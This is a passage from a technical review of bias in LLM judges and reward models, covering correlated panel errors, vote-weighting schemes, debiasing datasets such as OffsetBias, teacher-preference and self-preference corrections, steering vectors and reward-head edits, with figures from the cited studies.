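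The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, but on 17% with a correlation of 0.391. For nine judges, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.95, and adding more judges of this kind can't raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

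All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even on the 319 items where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these errors are open to dispute. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where the correct choice is known in advance.

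Changing the prompt wording, label order or sampling temperature made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

More judges didn't help in a later study either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) ran 32 judges on the same three language-inference datasets that Kohli used and found that the panel had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. It also measured how well the panel reproduced the spread of human opinion, such as a 60–30–10 split between three labels. By that measure, the 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people.

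None of these figures measures generator preference. In language inference, the judges label pairs of sentences, so there is no competing generator to favour. RewardBench does contain models' answers, but Kohli didn't break down the errors by generator. Correlated errors and generator preference can also occur separately. Nine judges that all misread the same hard questions make highly correlated errors, but those errors may affect every generator equally. If the judges instead each give the same generator a small bonus and otherwise err independently, the correlation is close to zero, but the whole bonus remains in the panel's score.

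The effective number of votes is still useful for calculating a panel's margin of error. With 2.18 effective votes instead of 9, the judges' contribution to the uncertainty is about twice as large as it would be if all nine votes were independent. To measure bias, a developer has to compare the panel's average error on each generator's answers, using human labels or checkable tasks.

### Panels against their best member

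Kohli also compared the panel's majority vote with its most accurate member. The last column shows how the panel would do in a simulation where the judges keep their individual error rates but err independently. The simulation allows for some items being harder than others.

| Dataset | Panel | Best judge | Independent judges (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (language inference) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
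| SNLI (language inference) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the better explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge clearly beat the panel on three datasets and tied with it on the fourth. On MNLI, removing any one of six judges made the panel more accurate, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy the most, by 1.3 points.

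This seems to contradict PoLL, where the panel came out ahead. Kohli isn't quite right that it did so because Verga and colleagues compared it with the average judge, which a panel beats easily. Their main comparison was with GPT-4, which wasn't on the panel, and they also listed every member's result. The best member agreed with human annotators slightly more than the panel did on three of the five question-answering datasets, and slightly less on the other two. The largest difference in kappa was 0.015. So the two studies mostly agree. A panel does about as well as its best member when the members have similar skill, and worse when one judge is much better than the rest.

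The best judge on a panel also changes from task to task. Among the PoLL judges, Haiku was best on three datasets and Command R on two. Averaged over all five, the panel's kappa was 0.861, Haiku's 0.853 and Command R's 0.844. In Kohli's study, Qwen3-32B was the best judge on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. A developer needs human labels to know which judge to pick, and without them a panel is the safer choice, even if it is seldom the most accurate.

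For a leaderboard, it can be worth giving up two or three points of accuracy to avoid a bias that always helps the same company. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more accurate than the panel on RewardBench, but if it were the only judge, there would be no other votes to offset any bias towards other Claude models. On LiveCodeBench, the most accurate judge was GPT-5, whose self-preference ratio was 20.

### Does mixing model families help?

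The usual advice is to choose judges from different families. This makes sense as protection against the family preference that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it does much less to reduce errors in general.

In Kohli's data, the correlation between two judges' errors was only 0.047 higher when the judges came from the same family, though the panel had just two same-family pairs. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.603, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best judges tend to fail on the same difficult items, and keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges with 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the average of 2.09 for groups of seven from the same panel.

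*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026), a reliability audit, reached a similar conclusion with tasks closer to real grading. It used two sets of paired answers, one of them designed to mislead judges, and first built panels by sampling the same judge several times. On the misleading set, the correlation between the samples' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula above, five votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

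Panels that mixed different models also did worse than equally accurate independent judges would have. The researchers conclude that mixing model families doesn't by itself make judges independent when they all get the same prompt. Giving each judge a different prompt might help, but Kohli's prompt experiments don't show whether it would, because all nine judges received the same new wording each time.

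Choosing judges whose errors differ looks more promising than choosing by brand. In the study with 32 judges, the researchers started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. This raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of how varied the judges' errors were by 25% to 56%. The judges removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can evidently add more to a panel than a stronger one if its errors are unusual. The gains in accuracy are small, however, and finding the right swap requires human labels.

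### Weighting the judges

Most panels give every judge an equal vote, although Qian, Sun and colleagues point out in *Who can we trust?* that reliability varies a lot between judges and tasks. Kohli tested three alternatives. One weighted each vote by the judge's accuracy. Another, the Dawid-Skene method, estimated each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement, without human labels. The third used the correlations between judges' errors to give less weight to redundant judges.

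| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by correlation | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two alternatives closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the simulated independent panel. Weighting by correlation closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel 2.5 points worse on AlphaNLI, so Kohli considers this weighting unstable. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges rather than in how they are combined.

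That is too strong, because giving the best judge all the weight is also a way of combining votes, and on the last three datasets it would close between 33% and 46% of the gap. Weighting by accuracy failed because the judges' weights were too similar. On MNLI, their accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the four best judges together had less weight than the five worst. The weights could therefore break ties but never overturn a majority.

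Other methods try to model what the judges have in common. CARE, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the quality of an answer from other influences that several judges share. According to Kohli, it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%. A simple model of this kind treats judge *j*'s score as

$$s_j = q + c_j h + \varepsilon_j$$

where *q* is quality, *h* is a shared influence such as the answer's style, *c<sub>j</sub>* is how strongly the judge responds to it, and *ε<sub>j</sub>* is noise. Suppose three judges have *c* values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Their plain average rewards the style with a strength of 0.47. With weights of −0.5, 0.5 and 1, the style cancels out exactly (−0.4 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0), and since the weights add up to 1, quality still counts in full.

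If the judges' noise is independent, these weights produce 4.5 times the variance of the plain average. They also depend on estimates of *c* that may be wrong, and a negative weight magnifies any mistake, which probably helps explain why weighting by correlation was so erratic. The method can't work if the judges all respond equally to the style. With *c* at 0.5 for all three, any weights that add up to 1 leave the style with a strength of 0.5.

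A more basic difficulty is that quality and style both make judges agree, so the scores alone can't separate the two. A model like this also needs an assumption about how quality behaves, or some human labels. Kohli expects CARE to hit the same limit as the other methods, because judges from different families make such similar errors, but didn't test this. The 25% figure also measures error in general, not generator preference.

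A different approach is to limit the influence of any single judge. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky show in *RoPoLL* that one faulty judge can bias an ordinary panel's combined score without limit, and they propose a more robust rule for combining scores. This should protect a leaderboard from one judge that gives its own answers extreme scores. But if most of the panel favoured the same generator, the rule would strengthen the bias by treating the fair judge as the outlier.

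## Debiasing datasets and edits to the grader

Panels and ensembles leave each grader as it is and rely on the others to offset its bias. A developer can also change the grader itself, by training it on preference pairs that contradict the bias or by editing its weights or activations. Most of these methods target a bias toward features of the writing, such as length or a confident tone, and only a few directly target a preference for particular language models.

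### Attractive answers that are wrong

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) found that judges could often tell a right answer from a wrong one when both had a similar style, but failed when the wrong one looked more impressive. On a question about whether exercise is good for mental health, GPT-3.5 and four open-weight judges rejected a plain, correct answer in favour of one that cited a 2019 study as proof that vigorous exercise can cure symptoms.

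The researchers wanted training pairs with the same conflict between appearance and correctness. They first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but had difficulty getting ones that were hard enough. Asking for specific kinds of error worked better, and they settled on two methods.

For *off-topic* pairs, GPT-4 turns an instruction into a similar one that needs a different answer. For example, it changed a request for ten ways to conserve energy into one for ten ways to save water at home. The good answer responds to the original instruction and comes from GPT-3.5 or an existing dataset. The bad answer is GPT-4's response to the variant. In the example, the water list is longer and more detailed than the energy list, but it doesn't answer the original request.

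For *erroneous* pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus writes the bad answer by responding to the original instruction with a deliberate fault, such as a factual error, a missing part or an irrelevant digression. In one example, the first step in a fluent guide to opening an online store is to get a physical shop. The good answer again comes from an existing dataset.

GPT-4 then checked that the answers meant to be bad were bad. To remove easy pairs, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary preference data judge every pair, and discarded those that both got right. These checks removed about 60% of the pairs and left 8,504. The bad answer was off-topic in 3,062 of them and contained errors in the other 5,442.

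Park and colleagues tested the OffsetBias data on FsfairX, a reward model that also appears in the CHARM experiments. Training FsfairX further on new data risked erasing what it had already learned, so they trained a second reward model on OffsetBias and 71,500 of FsfairX's original pairs, then averaged the weights of the two models.

| RewardBench category | FsfairX | With OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
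| Chat | 99.4 | 97.2 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 80.7 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 90.6 |
| Overall | 85.8 | 89.8 |

The gain on Chat Hard is about 71 of its 456 pairs, and the loss on Chat is about 8 of 358. Some of the gain could come from averaging the weights, since there was no control for averaging without OffsetBias.

The experiment with LLM judges did have a suitable control, because the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 268,000 ordinary preference examples both with and without OffsetBias. Adding OffsetBias raised agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 73.7% to 77.9%. On the adversarial parts of LLMBar, a benchmark with misleading answers, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 76.3%.

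The LLMBar result is partly due to the training data resembling the benchmark, since the method for making off-topic pairs copies the one used to build part of LLMBar. Removing these pairs from training lowered the judge's accuracy on all of LLMBar from 81.4% to 67.2%, but barely affected its MT-Bench result. More than 90% of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar, so the 15.6-point rise there probably overstates the benefit for ordinary conversations.

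### Penalising one feature at a time

OffsetBias lets GPT-4 determine which attractive features the bad answers have. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) picked the features for *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* themselves: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

The study measured a grader's response to a feature by having a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. Both versions are rewrites, so both should contain any traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The study's *miscalibration* rate is how often a grader and the human majority chose different answers, and it does not depend on the grader's confidence.

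Four reward models trained on the Skywork preference data had an average miscalibration of 39.4%. The data already included OffsetBias, which evidently hadn't removed the problem. The researchers found a likely source in a sample of 2,500 training pairs. When only one answer in a pair had a list-like structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time. The reward models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

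The correction is called *counterfactual data augmentation*. The researchers found training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer unchanged, so only the rejected answer had the feature. They mixed in pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data close to ordinary conversations, then fine-tuned the reward models.

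Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench, but the results varied by feature.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The reward models hadn't overrated either of the two features that got worse. Before the correction, they chose structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic ones less often. The new pairs penalised both features anyway. Pairs like these shift a grader's preferences in one direction without setting a limit, so a developer should compare the grader's choices with people's before deciding which features to penalise.

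Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, extended the approach to 12 biases, including preferences for cited authorities and for a cheerful tone. Generator preference isn't one of the 12. Their measure, *bias sensitivity*, counts the pairs that a grader judges correctly at first but gets wrong once the researchers introduce the bias. They introduce most biases by adding the relevant feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. Excluding pairs that the grader got wrong from the start separates bias from lack of knowledge.

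For the training data, GPT-4o wrote extra wrong answers that emphasised a chosen feature. The reward model then compared the chosen answer with all the rejected ones at once. If *s*<sup>+</sup> is the score of the chosen answer, *s*<sup>−</sup> the score of the original rejected answer and *s̃<sub>i</sub>* the scores of the new ones, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{s^-/\tau} + \sum_i e^{\tilde{s}_i/\tau}}$$

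With only one rejected answer and *τ* = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers used *τ* = 0.5, which doubles the effect of every score difference.

The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. JudgeBench is a benchmark of difficult pairs where one answer is objectively correct.

| Training | Bias sensitivity | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 60.9% | 89.9% |
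| With OffsetBias | 29.6% | 61.4% | 89.3% |
| With the new wrong answers, compared in pairs | 14.4% | 63.1% | 88.9% |
| With the new wrong answers, compared all at once | 12.2% | 58.3% | 90.6% |

The new data account for most of the improvement. Comparing all the answers at once reduced bias sensitivity by only another 2.2 points, and JudgeBench accuracy fell by 4.8 points. The test also favours the new data over OffsetBias, because the new data target the same list of biases that the test covers.

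There are signs of overcorrection here too. The final Qwen reward model was right on 75.5% of the original pairs and on 80.5% after the researchers introduced the biases. For a version built on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 77.2% to 83.7%. A grader that ignored these features should do about equally well on both sets, so the reward models may now penalise them. The altered pairs may also have been easier, because the researchers kept most of them only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still picked the better answer. Bias sensitivity can't distinguish between these explanations because it counts only new mistakes. Adding the same features to the better answer would show whether the grader now penalises them.

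More debiasing data isn't always better. Zhou and colleagues also trained an LLM judge with one debiasing pair for every four ordinary ones, which gave a bias sensitivity of 10.8%. With equal numbers of each, bias sensitivity rose to 11.9% and accuracy on RewardBench fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

### Who writes the bad answers

GPT-4 wrote 7,460 of the 8,504 bad answers in OffsetBias, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other 1,044. The good answers came from GPT-3.5 and existing datasets. A grader could therefore get most of the pairs right by recognising GPT-4's writing and scoring it lower, without detecting any errors.

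The Bradley-Terry loss encourages this. Let *b* be the credit that a reward model gives to GPT-4's style, whatever the content. If GPT-4 wrote only the rejected answer, the margin between the two scores and the effect of *b* on the loss are

$$m = q_{\text{chosen}} - q_{\text{rejected}} - b, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = 1 - \sigma(m) > 0$$

where *q* is the rest of each answer's score. The derivative is always positive, so every training step on such a pair pushes *b* down. The push is 0.5 when the scores are level and 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by two points. If GPT-4 had written both answers, *b* would cancel out and the pair would leave it unchanged.

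Lowering *b* helps if the grader already overrates GPT-4. Park and colleagues suspect that many judges do, since GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in their training data. They suggest that learning to reject GPT-4's qualities may explain why OffsetBias works. But the loss doesn't prevent *b* from falling below zero. The researchers acknowledge that their counterexamples introduce "a bias in the opposite direction" and recommend OffsetBias only as a supplement to other data. In the reward model experiment, it made up about a tenth of the training pairs.

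OffsetBias may teach graders to mark down GPT-4 or Claude in general, but Park and colleagues didn't test for this. Their MT-Bench result is weak evidence against a strong effect. GPT-4 is usually the best of the six generators in that benchmark, so a heavy penalty on its answers should have reduced agreement with human voters, but agreement rose by 4.2 points. A direct test would compare how graders trained with and without OffsetBias score equally good answers from GPT-4 and other generators.

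The other two datasets have the same weakness, because GPT-4o wrote or rewrote the losing answers but not the winning ones. The tests in those studies would probably miss a penalty on GPT-4o's style, because the same model had usually rewritten both answers in a test pair. Having one model rewrite both answers in each training pair would remove this problem from the training data. CHARM's relabelled pairs have less of this problem, because the overrated generator's answers are still preferred in some of them.

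### Preference for the teacher model

Running GPT-4 as a judge is expensive, so developers often train a small open-weight model to imitate its verdicts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that such a judge also learns to favour GPT-4's answers, which they call *teacher preference bias*. Preference leakage is the reverse case, in which the generator, rather than the judge, learned from the teacher.

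The researchers trained two copies of Mistral-7B on the same set of about 3,400 comparisons, one with verdicts and written feedback from GPT-4 and the other with verdicts and feedback from GPT-3.5. They then tested both on pairs from OffsetBias in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer. The copy trained on GPT-4's judgments chose the better answer 18.2% of the time, and the copy trained on GPT-3.5's did so 26.9% of the time, although the two did about equally well on MT-Bench.

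All these scores are below the 50% that guessing would give, but that alone doesn't prove a preference for GPT-4. OffsetBias discarded the pairs that two other judges got right, so the remaining pairs are misleading by design. The difference between the two judges tested here is better evidence of a preference.

To find out whether the bias came from the verdicts or the feedback, the researchers kept only the comparisons where both teachers had chosen the same winner. The gap between the judges shrank from 8.7 points to 5.0, so training on the wording of GPT-4's feedback seems enough to create a preference. That feedback often praised depth and wealth of information, qualities typical of GPT-4's own answers. The researchers conclude that the verdicts contribute too, but the evidence is mixed, because the same filtering on a second training dataset widened the gap from 6.1 points to 7.3.

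Their correction, AGDe-Judge, adds an *assistant*, a cheaper model that doesn't share the teacher's preference. They tried GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B in this role. The method has three stages:

1. **Filter the verdicts.** The assistant judges the same comparisons as the teacher. A separate model, Llama 2 7B, learns from those where the two agree, using DPO. Its probabilities then show how strongly it supports each of the teacher's verdicts, and the researchers discard verdicts with weak support.
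2. **Rewrite the feedback.** The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers, then combines this list with the teacher's feedback. This shifts attention from minor strengths to major errors.
3. **Train the judge.** Mistral-7B learns from the remaining verdicts and the new feedback.

The support for a verdict in the first stage is the reward margin implied by DPO. If *M* is the trained model, *M*<sub>ref</sub> is the same model before training, and *y*<sub>w</sub> and *y*<sub>l</sub> are the answers that the teacher called better and worse, the margin is

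$$t = \log\frac{M(y_w \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{M(y_l \mid x)}{M_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

A large positive *t* means that training on the agreed verdicts made the winner much more probable relative to the loser. The researchers kept comparisons with a margin above 5.

| Judge | OffsetBias pairs | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 32.2% | 57.1% | 83.5% |
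| Taught by GPT-4 | 18.2% | 70.0% | 96.2% |
| Taught by GPT-3.5 | 26.9% | 69.5% | 93.1% |
| AGDe-Judge with GPT-3.5 | 39.1% | 71.5% | 94.7% |
| Taught by Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| AGDe-Judge with Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3% | 71.6% | 94.5% |

The correction more than doubled accuracy on the OffsetBias pairs and lowered the RewardBench score by less than two points. With Qwen as the assistant, however, the method scored only 1.3 points higher on those pairs than using Qwen as the teacher. Its main advantage over using Qwen as the teacher is that it keeps more of GPT-4's skill, which shows in the RewardBench score.

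The results also depend heavily on the margin threshold. With GPT-3.5 as the assistant, accuracy on the OffsetBias pairs was 27.7% with a threshold of 0, 39.1% with 5 and 23.9% with 10. Liu and colleagues explain that a high threshold leaves too little data. But rewriting the feedback without filtering any verdicts gave 33.5%, which is better than thresholds of 0 and 10, so some of this variation may be noise.

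GPT-4's answer is always the wrong choice in this test, so a judge that had learned to always reject GPT-4's answers would get a perfect score. The researchers also compared the judges' verdicts on GPT-4's MT-Bench answers with those of human annotators, and report that the correction reduced the bias there too. This is the better test because GPT-4's answer is often the better one on MT-Bench.

### Training judges towards a group

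*Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Genii, a method that uses a group of models in place of a teacher and needs no human labels. Each judge works alone after training, so using one takes less compute than using a panel.

Despite the name, the models don't vote on which answer is better. Each one takes a turn at answering a prompt five times, and the others answer it too. A text encoder turns every answer into an embedding, and an answer's score is its average similarity to the other models' answers. With *m* models, the score of answer *y* from model *i* is

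$$S(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos\big(\text{Emb}(y),\ \text{Emb}(y_j)\big)$$

where *y<sub>j</sub>* is the answer from model *j*, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers from the whole group become a preference pair, and every model trains on it with DPO. Genii therefore teaches models to write answers like the group's, in the hope that this will also make them better judges. It rewards agreement, so if most of the group makes the same mistake, that mistake can become the chosen answer.

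The researchers tested the judges on factual questions from NQ, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. They paired each wrong answer from the judge with a correct one from another model. The table shows how often the judge chose its own wrong answer before and after training. One group mixed three model families, and the other contained only Qwen models.

| Judge | Group | NQ | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
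| Llama 3.1 8B | Mixed | 7.0% → 5.1% | 3.1% → 1.6% | 4.0% → 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Mixed | 32.4% → 28.9% | 40.6% → 34.4% | 46.4% → 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Mixed | 63.5% → 52.1% | 62.9% → 50.4% | 70.1% → 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen only | 35.1% → 17.3% | 40.5% → 21.1% | 32.0% → 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen only | 63.5% → 29.6% | 62.9% → 34.7% | 70.1% → 40.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen only | 48.2% → 38.1% | 45.5% → 39.0% | 21.4% → 31.1% |

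The rate fell in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, where it rose by almost 10 points. Accuracy on ordinary judging benchmarks mostly improved as well, though Llama lost 1.3 points on UltraFeedback and 4.9 on PreferenceBench.

It is less clear that Genii made the judges fairer to other models. The wrong answers in the test came from the models before training, so each trained judge was grading answers from its own earlier version, which it had partly learned not to write. The researchers confirmed that these answers had higher perplexity after training. The trained judge might favour its new answers just as much, which could be checked by having it write new ones for the test.

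An ablation gives similar evidence. When the researchers ignored the similarity scores and picked the chosen and rejected answers at random, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rate in the mixed group still fell from 65.5% to 54.0%, compared with 50.6% when they used the scores. About three quarters of this model's improvement therefore didn't depend on agreement with the group. For Gemma, however, training on random pairs raised the rate, so the scores mattered there.

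The table also gives little support to the idea that models from different families correct each other's biases. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved much more in the group that contained only Qwen models, perhaps because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave better answers than Llama or Gemma. Roytburg and colleagues recommend replacing the judge's wrong answers with another model's. Liu and colleagues didn't do this, so some of the improvement may reflect better judgement rather than less bias.

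### Steering vectors

Retraining takes data and computing time, and it can damage other skills. A *steering vector* changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. As the model runs, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The developer adds a fixed list of numbers **v** to the activations **h** of one layer:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

where *α* sets the strength. If self-preference corresponds to one direction in these activations, moving them the opposite way should reduce it.

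Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. The model compared its own one-sentence summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's. The researchers used the majority verdict of Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the standard. When Llama chose its own summary, they called the self-preference justified if the majority agreed and unjustified if it preferred GPT-3.5's.

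The researchers built the vectors in two ways. The *averaging* method takes Llama's mean activations over unbiased verdicts and subtracts the mean over biased ones. The *optimisation* method searches for a vector that raises the probability of the desired verdict and lowers that of the biased one. They built each kind twice, once with prompts that told Llama which summary was its own and once without that information.

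The table shows how many of Llama's original verdicts each method reversed. An ideal correction would reverse all the verdicts in the first column of figures and none in the other two.

| Method | Unjustified choices of its own summary | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaging, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
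| Optimisation, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimisation, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning with DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |

Three of the four vectors reversed 97% of the unjustified choices, while a prompt that warned Llama about self-preference reversed none. But the averaging vectors reversed nearly as many justified choices. They seem to bias Llama against its own summaries, so that it chooses the other summary regardless of which is better.

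The averaging vector can do more harm than good. Suppose a judge chooses its own answer 100 times and is right 70 times. The averaging vector with authors hidden would correct 29 of the 30 mistakes but reverse 61 of the 70 correct choices, leaving only 38 right. DPO would correct 15 mistakes and introduce 8, leaving 77 right. On these figures, the vector helps only if at least 47% of the judge's choices of its own answer are wrong, without counting the damage to its other verdicts. DPO's figures may slightly overstate its performance, because the researchers describe training it on all the examples of all three kinds.

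The outside judges' verdicts are also a doubtful standard in the cases that matter most, those labelled unjustified. When Barzdukas and colleagues checked the verdicts by hand, people agreed with 80.2% of them overall but with only 43.8% in those cases. By human judgement, more than half of Llama's supposedly unjustified choices may therefore have been right, and a vector that reverses 97% of them would often replace a good verdict with a bad one.

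### Editing the reward head

Reward models allow a simpler edit. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights of the *reward head*, the final linear layer that produces the score.

The method first learns how features such as length, confidence and sycophancy appear in the internal representation. It uses natural differences between answers, together with rewrites that make an answer longer or shorter, for example. For each feature *a*, it then calculates the direction **c**<sub>*a*</sub> in which the representation tends to move as the feature increases. The edit reduces the weight that the reward head **w** puts on that direction:

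$$\mathbf{w}' = \mathbf{w} - \lambda\, \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c}_a}{\mathbf{c}_a\cdot\mathbf{c}_a}\, \mathbf{c}_a$$

With *λ* = 1, moving along **c**<sub>*a*</sub> no longer affects the score. Suppose the representation has two numbers, one for length and one for substance, and the reward head gives them weights of 2 and 1. A long, thin answer with values (3, 1) scores 7, and a short, substantial one with values (1, 3) scores 5. If the direction for length is (1, 0), an edit with *λ* = 0.5 changes the weights to 1 and 1, and both answers score 4. With *λ* = 1, the weights are 0 and 1, so the short answer scores 3 and the long one scores 1.

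The edit can go wrong if longer answers in the data also tend to have more substance. The direction for length might then be (1, 1), and a full edit would produce weights of 0.5 and −0.5, so substance would count against an answer. BiasReducer limits this risk by testing different values of *λ* on held-out preference pairs and rejecting those that reduce accuracy too much.

For a new set of answers, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the top edit or several together. This step needs no human labels, but it doesn't show whether a feature should affect the scores. For example, confidence may rank highly because the correct answers in a dataset happen to be more confident.

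The researchers tested five reward models on cases where style and quality tend to conflict. Arena-StyleConflict is a set of such cases drawn from Arena votes. The table shows the average gain in percentage points, compared with a retraining method called RRM.

| Benchmark | RRM | BiasReducer, one edit | BiasReducer, several edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 4.2 | 6.2 | 8.3 |
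| Arena-StyleConflict | 4.8 | 15.7 | 18.0 |
| JudgeBiasBench (Zhou and colleagues' test) | 4.6 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

The largest gain was for a Mistral reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, from 20.3% to 56.1%. These benchmarks favour any method that reduces the reward for style, even one that reduces it too much, so they can't show whether the edited models treat style fairly. The researchers also used an edited reward model to train other models. Claude Sonnet 5 judged those models' answers less wordy and less sycophantic, and of similar quality.

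The features that Liu and colleagues name don't include generator identity. In principle, a developer could calculate a direction for "written by GPT-4" and remove it in the same way, but like subtracting each generator's average score, this would also remove credit that GPT-4 deserves. To separate style from quality, the developer would need answers with the same content in different generators' wording.

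## Comparing corrections on the same graders

The studies described so far mostly compare one correction with an uncorrected grader, and each uses its own graders and data, so their results are hard to rank. A few others have tested several corrections side by side, but they mainly measure agreement with people and resistance to biases such as length, and provide little evidence about whether graders favour particular language models.

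### Nine strategies on five judges

The broadest comparison is *Judging the Judges*, in which Soumik tried nine prompting and voting strategies on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. One of the nine is the baseline, a short prompt for a verdict and a reason. The judges compared 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and about 200 misleading pairs from LLMBar. Another 375 pairs, made for the study, tested for position, length and format bias and for preferences between generators.

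The main results cover the baseline and four other strategies. The table shows agreement with the benchmarks' labels, averaged over the five judges.

| Strategy | Procedure | MT-Bench | LLMBar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One short prompt | 63.5% | 75.5% |
| Position swap | Both orders, with a tie if the verdicts differ | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Rubric | Scores from 1 to 10 on five criteria | 64.5% | 74.1% |
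| Step-by-step reasoning | A written analysis before the verdict | 65.7% | 80.1% |
| Combined | All three together | 68.2% | 70.9% |

The effects varied widely between judges, which the averages don't show. On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised Claude's agreement from 58.0% to 69.5% and Gemini Flash's from 63.5% to 71.0%, but barely changed the results for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. The rubric barely helped most judges and lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar by 8 points. Step-by-step reasoning never made a judge worse on either benchmark, and Soumik recommends it for judges that a developer hasn't tested.

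The scoring of ties explains much of the contrast between the two benchmarks. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs a tie, while four of the five judges did so only 3% or 4% of the time under the baseline, so a strategy that produces more ties can score higher. LLMBar has no tied pairs, so every tie a judge gives counts as a mistake. When a judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers, one of its two verdicts must be right. A single judgement would therefore get about half of these pairs right, while position swap calls them all ties and gets none right. The average loss of 6 points is consistent with about 12% of verdicts changing with the order. Most of this loss would disappear on a leaderboard that counts a tie as half a win.

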